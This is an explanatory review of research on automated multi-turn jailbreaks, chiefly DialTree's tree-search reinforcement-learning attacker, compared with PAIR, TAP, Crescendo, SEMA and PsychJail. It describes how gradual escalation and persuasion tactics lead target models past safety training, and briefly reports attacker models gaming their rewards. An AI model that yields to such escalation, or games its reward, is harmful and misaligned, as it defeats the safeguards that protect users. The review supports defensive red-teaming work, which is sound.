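# Finding multi-turn jailbreaks with tree search and on-policy reinforcement learning

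## What is a multi-turn jailbreak, and why search for one automatically?

A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages in a conversation that gets a language model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Developers of language models, which power chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, look for jailbreaks to find weaknesses before other people do. This practice is called red-teaming. At first people did it by hand, but since 2022 researchers have also built attacker models, which are language models that write messages to test another model, called the target.

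Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) introduced DialTree, a method for training such an attacker, in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. The attacker holds whole conversations with a target and learns from the ones that end in a jailbreak. During training, it tries several messages at each point in a conversation, so the conversations branch into a tree. DialTree combines older techniques, most of which were developed separately.

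### Safety training and refusal

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing, some of it harmful. Developers then train it further to answer helpfully and decline certain requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations that contain the right reply. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper on automated attackers, describes both methods as part of the safety training of modern reasoning models.

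In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) based the score on human choices. People talked to a chatbot built by Anthropic, and at every turn they picked the more harmful of two candidate replies. The team trained a second model to predict those choices and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while the other types of model in the study did not. A system that generated sixteen replies and kept the two least harmful was the hardest to attack, but it tended to achieve this by being evasive. A model that refuses every request is harmless but unhelpful, so developers cannot simply maximize refusal.

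This kind of refusal is a learned tendency, not a hard-coded rule, so a request that looks unlike anything in the safety training may get through. Wallace and colleagues list rewording, fictional role-play and indirection among the common methods. They distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which text planted in, say, a web page hijacks a model working for someone else.

Suppose a chatbot's operator has told it not to reveal the ending of a film. If a user asks for the ending outright, the chatbot declines. In this example, a jailbreak is any message or series of messages that gets the chatbot to reveal the ending anyway.

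### Why developers attack their own models

Ganguli and colleagues describe red-teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating it to avoid them. To do the probing by hand, they recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, paid most of them between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and collected 38,961 attacks, most of them one to four turns long. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks, so the dataset reflects the habits of a small group.

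*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write test questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier decided whether each reply was offensive. Without any special training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, which exposed more than 18,000 failures without anyone writing the tests by hand. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised the share above 40%, but 78% of its questions then contained the word "invisible". It had settled on one pattern that worked, despite a penalty meant to keep it close to its starting point. Finding the same failure repeatedly is of limited use to a developer, and the tension between success and variety has persisted in trained attackers since.

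Developers also need more attacks than they used to. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers already train models to resist attacks collected from human testers, prompted language models and real use. But these collections are small enough that a model can learn the particular attacks in them and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

### What a conversation adds

Jailbreak research naturally started with single messages, but people use chat assistants in conversation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a benchmark for comparing multi-turn attacks, explain that this matters for safety because a model answers each message in light of the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. Early turns can set up a harmless-looking frame and introduce assumptions, so the model may already have accepted part of the framing by the time the request becomes specific.

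A user of the film chatbot might ask about the director's earlier work, then the main characters, and later which of them could plausibly return in a sequel. The user never directly asks for the ending. A filter that reads one message at a time has little reason to flag any of these messages, because the intent is apparent only when they are read together. The user can also adapt to each reply. If the chatbot won't discuss the sequel, asking about the soundtrack may work instead.

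Several measurements support the claim that conversations expose more failures than single messages. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which human testers using conversations succeeded on over 70% of a standard set of harmful requests, against defences that kept the success rate of automated single-message attacks below 10%. But skilled humans wrote the conversations and programs wrote the single messages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using several turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that messages that look benign alone can work as an attack inside a dialogue. It also compared its dialogues with single prompts from a different generator, so the number of turns was not the only difference.

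Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation helps an attacker only by adding more attempts or more text, in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a survey that organises a field's research). They put the same harmful requests to four models in three ways: once, outright; repeatedly, with minor rewording after each refusal; and at the end of a conversation that began on safe related topics and grew gradually more sensitive. On GPT-4o, the outright request succeeded 12% of the time, repeated requests 18% and gradual escalation 71%. The order was the same for the other three models.

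Their second experiment, which held the number of turns fixed and varied the order of the preparatory questions, gave less clear results. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded in 82% of cases when the questions grew steadily more severe, compared with 46% when they were all mild and 48% when their order was random. On the two Vicuna models, which are older and weaker, mild questions throughout worked exactly as well as rising ones. The arrangement of a conversation seems to matter most against models with stronger safety training, while an attacker may need only some harmless preamble against a weak model.

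### Policies, rewards and trees

If the arrangement of the messages matters, an attacker has to choose each message with later ones in mind. Reinforcement learning is a set of methods for learning to make such choices.

The attacker's policy is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next message. In practice, the policy is the attacker model itself, which has billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The reward is a score for the conversation's outcome, such as 1 if the film chatbot gave away the ending and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the weights so that messages from high-scoring conversations become more probable.

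Supervised fine-tuning trains the attacker to imitate existing conversations. It is a sensible way to begin because most language models refuse to write attacks until they have been trained to, but the attacker is trained only on the moves that appear in the examples. On-policy learning uses conversations that the current version of the attacker has just produced. After each update, the attacker has new conversations with the target and learns from the results, including its new mistakes. This takes more compute because every round of training needs new conversations.

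Tree search is a way to choose which conversations to have. From a given point in a conversation, the attacker tries several next messages instead of one, then several more after each reply. The resulting branches share all the turns before that point. The number of branches grows quickly (three alternatives at each of five turns make 243 complete dialogues), so any practical method also prunes, dropping branches that look unpromising or exceed a set number.

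### Earlier methods

Automated single-message attacks came before multi-turn ones. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023) optimises a string of characters, often nonsense to a human reader, to make the target more likely to begin an affirmative answer. Methods like this often need access to the target's internals, and Wallace and colleagues say the resulting attacks do not transfer easily to other models.

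PAIR, from the same year, replaced the string with ordinary language. An attacker model proposes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) points out that the target doesn't see the attack history, so each revision reaches it as the first message of a new conversation. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) let PAIR's attacker explore several revisions at once and discard the weak ones. This made the search a tree, but TAP did not continue a dialogue with the target or train the attacker.

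Crescendo extended the attack over a conversation. It starts with innocuous questions and steers towards the forbidden goal step by step, building on the target's latest reply. ActorAttack builds its dialogues around people and things connected to the goal, and X-Teaming divides the work among several model instances that plan, write and revise. All three use language models without training them further. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) argued in *MRJ-Agent* that the multi-turn attacks then available were rigid because they relied on human-designed formats and the attacker model's existing conversational ability.

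MRJ-Agent and MTSA both train a multi-turn attacker on pairs of attempts in which one did better than the other. MRJ-Agent first breaks a goal into less conspicuous questions and tests these on several models, while MTSA uses resampled dialogues. This training teaches the attacker which of two known attempts to favour, but does not by itself make it search for new ones.

Jailbreak-R1 uses reinforcement learning, after an imitation stage and a stage meant to encourage variety, but it produces only single messages and cannot respond to the target's replies.

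The table compares these methods. Most of the entries are based on a comparison by Guo and colleagues, who propose a competing method. The entries for Crescendo and MRJ-Agent are based on the descriptions above.

| Method | Target sees earlier turns | Training of the attacker | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | No | None | None |
| PAIR | No | None | None |
| TAP | No | None | During the attack |
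| Jailbreak-R1 | No | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | None |
| Crescendo | Yes | None | None |
| ActorAttack | Yes | None | None |
| X-Teaming | Yes | None | None |
| MRJ-Agent | Yes | Imitation, then preferences | None |
| MTSA | Yes | Imitation, then preferences | None |
| DialTree | Yes | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | During training |

### Searching during the attack and searching during training

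TAP and DialTree both grow trees, but they do so at different times and for different purposes.

TAP searches during the attack. Against the film chatbot, it would try several approaches, keep the ones that got closest, vary those, and stop when the chatbot revealed the ending. It would start from scratch on the next film, because the search doesn't change the attacker's weights. Every branch also requires queries to the model under test. Guo and colleagues counted around 40 on average for TAP and PAIR, and they note that a company selling access to its model may limit or block a client that sends too many.

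DialTree searches during training, against a small model that the researchers run themselves. It branches several conversations from a shared opening. Some succeed and others fail, and training shifts the policy towards the messages that led to success. At test time, Guo and colleagues turn the tree search off, and the attacker holds a single conversation without branching, using what it has learned. The search is therefore done once, in advance, but the method depends on that learning transferring to targets it was not trained against, and on the automatic score having rewarded the right thing.

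GPT-Red combines reinforcement learning with search, querying its target repeatedly while it prepares an attack. In a test by Wallace and colleagues, even an untrained attacker did better by refining one attack over successive queries than by making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

It also makes methods hard to compare. When Zhang and colleagues gave five multi-turn attacks the same limits on turns, retries and queries, some lost much of their lead. Repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy could rival more elaborate ways of generating variety if a capable model wrote the messages and the retry rules were good. Part of the apparent advantage of better strategies in this literature therefore comes from making more attempts, which tree search also does.

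### The field in 2026

Li and colleagues count 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods in a literature search that ended in August 2026. They sort the methods into four overlapping families: attacks that escalate a dialogue, attacks that revise their strategy along the way, attacks that explore several related dialogues at once, and attacks that split a goal across separate sessions and then combine the pieces. They put TAP in the third family, although Guo and colleagues class it as single-turn. The classifications differ because Li and colleagues consider whether the attacker coordinates several queries, whereas Guo and colleagues consider whether the target can see the earlier ones.

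Tempest, from 2025, uses multi-turn tree search without training. It explores many dialogues in parallel and carries signs of partial compliance from one branch to another. In the survey's table of representative methods, four reinforcement-learning attackers follow a single dialogue and only one combines reinforcement learning with branching. The survey also has the least evidence on branching attacks. Li and colleagues ran their controlled experiments only on attacks that follow a single dialogue, because they found no implementation of a branching attack that they could separate into components.

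## How does a conversation become a decision problem?

Before reinforcement learning can train an attacker, researchers have to define what the attacker chooses, what information it has when choosing, and how to score the outcome. Guo and colleagues do this for DialTree by treating an attack dialogue as a series of decisions, one per turn. Other trained attackers use different definitions, which affect what an attacker can learn.

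### States, actions and replies

Each dialogue begins with a goal, *g*. In the film example, the goal is to get the chatbot to reveal the ending.

At every turn, the attacker writes a reasoning step *c*, to work out what to try next, and a message *q*. Together they form the attacker's action. The target answers the message with a reply *r*.

The state is the information available to the attacker when it acts. It consists of the goal and the full history of reasoning steps, messages and replies. After turn *t* it is:

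sₜ = { g, (c₁, q₁, r₁), …, (cₜ, qₜ, rₜ) }

The attacker's policy chooses the next action based on this state. After the target replies, the new reasoning, message and reply are added to the history, and the dialogue moves to its next state. The target's replies are partly random, so the same message can get different replies, and the only way to find out which one is to send it.

The state includes the whole conversation history because two situations that call for different messages could look identical from the latest reply alone. The drawback is that almost no state occurs twice, so the attacker can't memorise the best move for each one and has to generalise from similar conversations.

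A dialogue ends after five turns, or earlier if a guardrail classifier (a separate model that labels text as harmful or safe) scores a reply as a jailbreak. Guo and colleagues also limit each reply from the target model to 150 tokens (words or parts of words), so the classifier scores only the start of a long answer.

The attacker, the target and the classifier work from different information:

| | Attacker | Target | Classifier |
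|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker's reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Latest message and reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier messages and replies | Yes | Yes | No |

Hiding the goal and the reasoning from the target makes the test realistic, since the target can't see a real user's intentions either. It also lets the attacker plan explicitly without alerting the target. However, Guo and colleagues report no experiment without the reasoning step, so its contribution to DialTree's results is unknown.

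### Two turns of the film example

At the start, the state contains only the goal. The attacker might reason that a direct question will fail, but a question about the main character could get the chatbot talking about the plot. It then sends a message asking what the character wants when the film begins. The chatbot replies that she wants to leave her home town. The classifier gives the reply a low score, say 0.1, because it reveals nothing about the ending, and the dialogue continues.

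For the second turn, the attacker has the goal, its earlier reasoning, its first message and the chatbot's reply. It reasons that the chatbot will discuss the character's wishes and that following those wishes through the film leads to the ending, so it asks whether the character still wants to leave in the last scene. If the chatbot answers that she has already moved abroad, the classifier might score the reply 0.8, and the dialogue would end as a success. If the chatbot declines, the refusal becomes part of the state and the attacker has three turns left.

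The first message achieved nothing by itself, but it made the second one possible, so it is hard to decide which message to credit for the success.

### The objective

Guo and colleagues train the attacker to maximise this quantity:

E[ R(g, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

Here *y* is a complete dialogue, *R* is its reward, π_θ is the current attacker and π_ref is a reference version of it. *E* is the average over training goals and the current attacker's dialogues with the target. Since the reward is either 0 or 1, the first term is the share of dialogues that succeed.

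The second term penalizes the attacker for moving away from the reference. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For each dialogue, we divide the probability that the current attacker gives its own text by the probability that the reference gives the same text, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over dialogues. The target's replies cancel out of the ratio because the same fixed target produces them in both cases.

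Without a penalty, an attacker could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and Guo and colleagues use only 0.001. If the current attacker were a million times more likely than the reference to produce a particular winning dialogue, that dialogue would add about 0.014 to the penalty in the formula above, compared with a reward of 1.

The reference starts as the attacker trained only by imitation, but in the outline of the algorithm, Guo and colleagues replace it with the current attacker at the start of every iteration. If their code does the same, the penalty limits how far the attacker moves in one iteration, but not how far it can drift over the whole of training.

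### The reward

The reward has a simple rule:

R = 1 if the classifier's score for (g, qₜ, rₜ) is above 0.5 at any turn, and 0 otherwise

The classifier is HarmAug-Guard, a small model trained to reproduce the judgements of a larger one. It needs little enough compute to run on every reply during training.

This kind of reward gives no partial credit. The attacker gets no more for a strong hint from the film chatbot than for an outright refusal, and a success on the fifth turn counts the same as one on the first. The classifier also scores each turn separately, so if the chatbot gave away the ending in fragments over several replies, every reply might stay below the threshold.

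Guo and colleagues call the reward non-verifiable, unlike rewards in mathematics, where a program can compare a model's final answer with the known solution. A wrong answer can't pass that check just by sounding right. Jailbreaks have no known solution to compare against, so the classifier estimates harm from patterns it has learned. In one test, it flagged 27% of harmless requests.

Training makes such mistakes more common rather than averaging them out. If one kind of harmless reply reliably scores above 0.5, the attacker gets the full reward whenever it elicits that reply, so it learns to elicit it more often. In DialTree, a false positive also ends the dialogue before later turns that might have produced a real success.

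*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also trains a multi-turn attacker by reinforcement learning, shows how badly a poor reward can fail. One experiment rewarded the attacker whenever the target's answer contained no refusal. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target never refused, so the attacker earned full reward, but a stricter judge found no jailbreaks.

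SEMA's usual reward is harder to satisfy this way:

R = ½ × Alignment × (Risk + Detail)

The language model GPT-4.1-mini rates the final reply from 0 to 1 on each of the three qualities. Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original goal. It multiplies the rest of the formula, so a long and detailed reply about the film's soundtrack gets a reward of zero if the goal was the ending. When Feng and colleagues removed alignment from the formula, the attacker's average success rate against three targets fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often.

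DialTree's classifier also receives the goal, which should discourage the same kind of drift. But it combines relevance and harm in a single score, so a high score doesn't show which of them produced it. SEMA's graded reward can also distinguish a near miss from a refusal. It needs a call to a larger model for every dialogue, though, and still depends on that model's judgement.

### Planning every message in advance

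DialTree's attacker waits for each reply before writing the next message. SEMA's attacker is given only the goal and some general instructions, and it writes all its messages at once as a numbered list. The whole list is therefore a single action in the decision problem. A program sends the messages to the target one at a time, so the target still takes part in a real conversation, but the attacker never sees its replies.

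This makes the search much smaller. Suppose an attacker considers three messages at each turn and the film chatbot could answer each in two ways. Over five turns there are 7,776 dialogues but only 243 lists of messages. The attacker can also write many lists in one batch without waiting for the target.

Feng and colleagues give another reason to plan ahead. An attacker that reacts to replies can follow the target when it politely changes the subject, and the conversation then ends up on a harmless topic. An attacker that works from a fixed list avoids this.

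With a fixed list of prompts, the attacker also can't adapt to an unlucky reply. If the chatbot refuses to discuss the main character, an attacker whose list is built around her will keep asking about her.

*SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, trained an attacker that reads each reply instead of planning in advance, and compared it with SEMA on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Against the model that both had trained on, SEMA did slightly better, with a success rate of 79.0% to SEMA-Auto's 77.5%. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which neither had trained on, SEMA's rate fell to 54.8%, while SEMA-Auto's was 76.0%.

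One would expect this pattern if reading replies mainly helps with unfamiliar targets. An attacker can learn in advance how its training target usually responds, but a new target may respond differently. The comparison is not conclusive, however, because the two attackers were also trained differently.

An attacker that reads the target's replies does not always beat one that plans its turns in advance. TRACE, the attacker from *Not All Turns Matter*, reads every reply, but it averaged 53.5% across the five targets in the same AdvBench comparison, while SEMA averaged 74.5%. The two were about level on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

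Raising the turn limit helps both approaches only up to a point. When Feng and colleagues trained SEMA with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns, it did best at seven and got worse at ten. They suspect that the attacker model in this experiment, which had 3 billion parameters, was too small to write a good ten-turn plan. Guo and colleagues found that DialTree improved up to five turns and declined slightly at seven. They suggest that a single reward at the end gives too little guidance in a long dialogue, but neither team tested its explanation.

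### Deciding when to stop

An attacker that plans the conversation in advance can't tell when it has succeeded. In the AdvBench comparison, SEMA's dialogues always ran for seven turns, and the main success rate counted only the final reply. When Feng and colleagues counted a success at any turn, SEMA's average rose from 74.5% to 88.6%. Evidently, many dialogues produced a jailbreak at an earlier turn but ended with a reply that didn't count as one.

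Attackers that read replies often rely on an outside evaluator to end the dialogue. Feng and colleagues object that this can inflate success rates, because the dialogue stops as soon as the evaluator wrongly judges the attack successful. DialTree's training has the same weakness because its classifier decides when a dialogue has succeeded.

In SEMA-Auto, stopping is part of the attacker's action. From the second turn on, the attacker first writes a "continue" or "stop" marker, and adds a message only if it continues. It therefore has to judge for itself whether the last reply met the goal. SEMA-Auto averaged 2.7 turns on AdvBench.

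This extra choice was hard to learn. Within the first one or two updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker began either to always stop, which left it with a single message, or to always continue until it ran out of turns.

The trouble arose partly because the untrained attacker judged replies badly. It stopped after 35% of outright refusals and continued after 57% of replies that met the goal but came with a disclaimer. The training method then made recovery difficult because it compares dialogues about the same goal with one another. If the attacker never stops in any of them, none earns the bonus for stopping, and the attacker learns nothing from it.

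Feng and colleagues taught the attacker when to stop as a separate skill, using examples. They first fine-tuned it on dialogues that included the correct decisions. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4.1 scored every reply, and if the score was at least 0.9, the correct decision for the next turn was "stop". As they gave this supervision more weight, the attacker's accuracy at recognising success rose from 0.60 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. SEMA-Auto needs no evaluator during an attack, but it has learned GPT-4.1's standard of success, including any errors in it.

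That standard also determined how long the conversations became. The attacker averaged 1.02 turns with a threshold of 0.7 and 2.47 turns with a threshold of 0.95, while the final reward hardly changed. A lenient definition of success gives an attacker little incentive to use more than one turn. DialTree's threshold of 0.5 belongs to a different classifier, so these figures don't carry over directly, but its dialogues also end as soon as one reply passes.

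### Naming the tactic

*PsychJail*, from a separate team (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), keeps the reply-by-reply approach but divides each action into three parts. The attacker first analyses how the target interpreted its previous attempt, then chooses one of 40 persuasion tactics from social psychology, and finally writes a message, which is the only part the target receives.

The design follows the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory Friestad and Wright published in 1994. According to the theory, people keep reinterpreting what a persuader is trying to do, so an effective persuader must track their interpretation and adapt. PsychJail's analysis step is meant to make the attacker do this.

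DialTree's reasoning step could contain the same kind of analysis, but it is free text, so Guo and colleagues had to identify strategies by reading the dialogues themselves. PsychJail's labels let researchers count which tactics succeed against which model, and Feng and colleagues found a different pattern for each of the four targets they tested. These patterns are more useful to a developer than a success rate alone because they point to what needs fixing.

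The labels are informative only if they describe what the attacker does. Feng and colleagues report that two independent judges confirmed that the messages matched their stated tactics. The analysis step is harder to verify. The reward gives credit for early success only if every turn contains a well-formed analysis, but a well-formed analysis can still be wrong about the target.

A fixed list also limits what the attacker can discover. If the attacker finds an approach outside the 40 tactics, it has to mislabel it as one of them, whereas DialTree's free text can describe any approach. PsychJail averaged 87.3% success across its four targets, more than the methods it was compared with. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward rule, the extra weight on early success and the initial fine-tuning, so the figure doesn't measure how much the attacker gains from naming its tactics.

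## What does growing a tree of dialogues add?

To learn from its own conversations, an attacker needs many of them about each goal. The usual method is to start each conversation from the beginning, which makes them hard to compare. If one dialogue about the film reveals the ending and another doesn't, they probably differ in every message, so their outcomes are weak evidence about any single choice. But when two dialogues share their first three turns and only one succeeds, the difference comes from the attacker's later messages or from luck in the target's replies. Guo and colleagues grow a tree to get controlled comparisons of this kind at every turn.

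### How the tree grows

A tree begins with one goal and no messages. At each turn, DialTree takes every dialogue that is still open and does the following:

1. The attacker writes *n* candidate continuations, each with its own reasoning step and message. The number *n* is the branching factor.
2. The target answers each message.
3. The classifier scores each answer. If it finds a jailbreak, that dialogue closes as a success.
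4. Pruning rules drop some of the dialogues that have not succeeded.
5. The remaining dialogues stay open for the next turn, up to the limit of five.

With a branching factor of two, the attacker might write two opening questions, one about the film's main character and one about its soundtrack. The chatbot answers both without revealing the ending, so the attacker writes two follow-ups to each, which makes four dialogues. One follow-up about the character gets the chatbot to reveal the ending, and that dialogue stops. One follow-up about the soundtrack has no reasoning step, so DialTree drops it. In the third turn, the attacker writes two new messages for each of the two remaining dialogues.

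When the tree stops growing, DialTree collects every path from the root to the end of a surviving branch. Each path is a complete dialogue with a reward of 1 or 0, and dialogues that split from the same branch share the turns before the split.

DialTree samples the candidates at each point randomly, so some may be near copies of each other, and it has no rule to prevent this. LATR, a tree method for reasoning problems, drops branches that repeat the meaning of others, according to the review of related work in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

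### The pruning rules

If the attacker tried four messages at each point in the tree and no branches were pruned, five turns would produce 1,024 dialogues for a single goal. Guo and colleagues use three rules to keep the tree small and its dialogues usable.

The format rule drops a branch if the attacker's output lacks the reasoning step or the message, because a dialogue can't continue properly without both.

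The topic rule drops a branch if the attacker has drifted away from the goal. It uses a natural language inference classifier to estimate the probabilities that the attacker's latest message follows from the goal, contradicts it or does neither. DialTree drops the branch if the probability of contradiction is above 0.1.

This is a lenient and slightly odd test of relevance. A question about the film's main character neither follows from the goal of revealing the ending nor contradicts it, so it should pass as neutral. That is useful because a stricter rule might remove the indirect openings that multi-turn attacks depend on. But a question about the weather doesn't contradict the goal either, so it isn't obvious which messages the rule removes, although the experiments below suggest that it helps.

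The third rule caps the number of open dialogues per turn at *w*, and Guo and colleagues set *w* to 32. If more than 32 dialogues pass the other checks, DialTree keeps 32 of them at random, whereas TAP scores its branches and keeps the most promising. A random choice may discard a dialogue that was about to succeed, but it doesn't require judging how promising an unfinished dialogue is. It also avoids filling the training data with dialogues that look better than the attacker's usual output.

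Guo and colleagues give two different orders for these steps. In their main text, the target answers first, then the classifier checks for a jailbreak, and the pruning rules apply last. In their outline of the algorithm, the format and topic checks come before the target sees the message.

The topic check uses only the goal and the attacker's message, so the reply can't change its result. Checking before sending the message saves a query for every message that fails. But if a message fails the check and would still produce a jailbreak, the procedure in the main text keeps that dialogue as a success, while the one in the outline never sends the message. The outline also leaves out the random cap and the step that closes successful dialogues, so it is probably a simplified version of the program.

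### Counting the replies

The table shows upper bounds on the number of replies the target has to give for one goal, calculated from the published settings. The bounds assume that no dialogue succeeds early and no message fails the format or topic check.

| Turn | 32 separate dialogues | Tree, *n* = 2 | Tree, *n* = 4, cap of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 32 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 64 |
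| 4 | 32 | 16 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 128 |
| Total | 160 | 62 | 340 |

The narrow tree produces 32 complete dialogues from 62 replies because the dialogues share early replies. Generating 32 dialogues separately would take 160 replies.

The wide tree, which Guo and colleagues used for their main results, uses more queries than separate dialogues. The third turn produces 64 candidates, which the cap cuts to 32. Four messages from each of those make 128 candidates, which are again cut to 32, and the last turn produces another 128. Training then uses at most 32 dialogues for each goal. Most of the extra replies therefore go to branches that DialTree later discards, so a wide tree lets it try more alternatives but does not save queries.

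Sharing early turns also reduces the variety of opening messages. The 32 dialogues in the narrow tree have only two different openings and those in the wide tree have four, whereas 32 separate dialogues could each have a different one. If both openings in a narrow tree are poor, every dialogue in it begins badly.

Early success can make a tree's success rate lower than that of separate dialogues, because a branch stops dividing once it succeeds. Suppose that one of two opening messages gets the film chatbot to reveal the ending immediately, while the other leads nowhere. The first branch ends as a single successful dialogue, while the second keeps dividing and ends as 16 failures. Only one of the tree's 17 dialogues is then a success. If the attacker had instead used each opening in half of a set of separate dialogues, about half of them would have succeeded.

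The share of successful dialogues in a tree can therefore understate how well the attacker is doing. This matters because training compares each dialogue with the average for all dialogues about the same goal, which form a group. A group can also have fewer than the planned 32 dialogues, because Guo and colleagues do not sample more when pruning leaves too few.

### Comparing the tree with separate dialogues

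Guo and colleagues ran an ablation study, training versions of the attacker with one part missing to measure what each part of the method contributes. They used a smaller setup than for their main results, with 200 training goals, a branching factor of two and groups of up to 32 dialogues. They measured each attacker's success rate on HarmBench.

The version without a tree learns from separate dialogues. It uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the same algorithm DialTree applies to the dialogues from its trees. The table's averages are arithmetic means.

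| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with all pruning rules | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Tree without the format rule | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Tree without the topic rule | 61.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
| Tree without any pruning | 47.0% | 69.5% | 37.0% | 51.2% |
| Separate dialogues | 59.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% | 66.3% |

The full tree beat separate dialogues by almost ten points on average. In a wider test on ten targets, it averaged 77.3%, compared with just under 69% for separate dialogues. The gain ranged from nothing on Gemini-2.0-Flash to 16.5 points on Grok-4.

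More contact with the target during training is unlikely to explain the tree's advantage. Both versions trained on the same goals with the same settings, and the narrow tree needs at most 62 replies from the target per goal, while separate dialogues need up to 160.

Pruning may explain much of the tree's gain, though. Without any pruning, the tree did 15 points worse than separate dialogues. It also fell slightly below the attacker trained only by imitation, which averaged 53.2% on these three targets, so growing a tree was not enough by itself to improve the attacker. When only the format rule was removed, the tree did about as well as separate dialogues.

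Removing both rules caused a loss of 25 points, more than the two individual losses combined. Each rule seems to limit the damage when the other is missing. A tree probably needs such filters more than separate dialogues do, because a malformed or irrelevant message near its start can have many descendants that all take up places in the group.

Guo and colleagues don't make clear whether the version without a tree applied the same format and topic checks to its separate dialogues. They list it as DialTree without tree rollout, which suggests that the other parts stayed in place, but they also call it the vanilla GRPO baseline. If it used the same checks, the ten-point difference measures the effect of the tree. If it didn't, the difference measures the combined effect of the tree and the checks, and the fairer comparison is with the unpruned tree, which did worse than the separate dialogues.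 An experiment that applied identical checks to both versions would show how much the tree itself adds.

The smaller differences also call for caution, because the table gives only one success rate for each version, and DialTree's rates varied by several points between training runs in a separate test. Results on ten targets can't be counted as ten repetitions of the experiment, since a single pair of trained attackers could have produced them all, and a lucky training run would raise the scores on many targets at once.

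### Depth and width

The gains that Guo and colleagues found as they raised the turn limit from one to five are hard to attribute to longer dialogues alone, because a deeper tree also contains more dialogues. With two branches at each point, a tree has two dialogues after one turn, eight after three and 32 after five. The number of dialogues matters by itself, since the success rate on Mistral-7B rose from 71.5% to 86.5% when Guo and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32. If they held the branching factor at two throughout the depth experiment, an attacker with a higher turn limit learned from more dialogues as well as longer ones.

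A shortage of dialogues probably didn't cause the slight dip at seven turns, because a cap of 32 would keep the number of complete dialogues level from the fifth turn onwards. The computation needed would keep growing, from at most 62 replies at five turns to at most 190 at seven.

Width raises a similar question. Guo and colleagues tested branching factors of one (a conversation without branches), two and four, and found steady gains as the factor rose. But going from two to four raises the maximum number of replies from 62 to 340, and the attacker could use 340 replies to hold 68 separate five-turn dialogues. Guo and colleagues do not compare the wide tree with a set of separate dialogues like this, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of branching from the benefit of talking to the target more.

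The gain from width also differs a lot between targets. Two experiments used 500 training goals, a limit of five turns and groups of 32, one with a branching factor of two and the other with four. The wider tree raised the success rate from 68.5% to 81.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 51% to 86% on GPT-4o, and only from 83.5% to 85% on Mistral-7B. The 51% figure may partly reflect an unlucky run, because training with a narrow tree on only 200 goals reached 77.5% on GPT-4o.

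### Branching where the model is uncertain

DialTree tries the same number of messages from every open dialogue, whether or not the choice there matters. Other methods look for the points where a choice is most likely to change the outcome.

*TreeRL* (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics and programming problems. The model first writes several complete answers. The program then finds the tokens in these answers to which the model gave the lowest probability, which the paper treats as a sign of uncertainty, or entropy. The model writes new continuations from those points. Common branching points include words such as "but", "since" and "wait", where an argument may change direction.

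In TreeRL's standard setup, the model writes six answers to a problem, picks two uncertain points in each, and writes two continuations from each point. This produces 30 answers with about as much compute as 16 separate ones. Because the six original answers are independent, TreeRL starts from more varied openings than a single DialTree tree.

Hou and colleagues compared this with branching at random points and with no branching at all. They counted a problem as solved if at least one answer was right:

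| Method | Smaller budget: solved | Tokens | Larger budget: solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching at uncertain points | 56.9% | 22,268 | 71.0% | 77,768 |
| Branching at random points | 54.8% | 24,213 | 70.0% | 89,452 |
| Separate answers | 52.4% | 19,858 | 67.4% | 79,367 |

Even random branching beat separate answers, though it used more tokens. Branching at uncertain points added another one or two percentage points while using fewer tokens than random branching. The comparison at the larger budget is more convincing because the uncertainty-based tree also used slightly fewer tokens than separate answers.

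Training on these trees also improved the model. With a 14-billion-parameter model, TreeRL averaged 44.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 41.6% for training on separate answers. TreeRL also uses the tree to score individual steps, so branching was not the only difference. But when Hou and colleagues kept the step scores and trained on only 16 of the 30 answers, the average fell by 3.2 points, to about the level of training on separate answers. Much of TreeRL's advantage therefore seems to come from getting more training examples from the same amount of generation.

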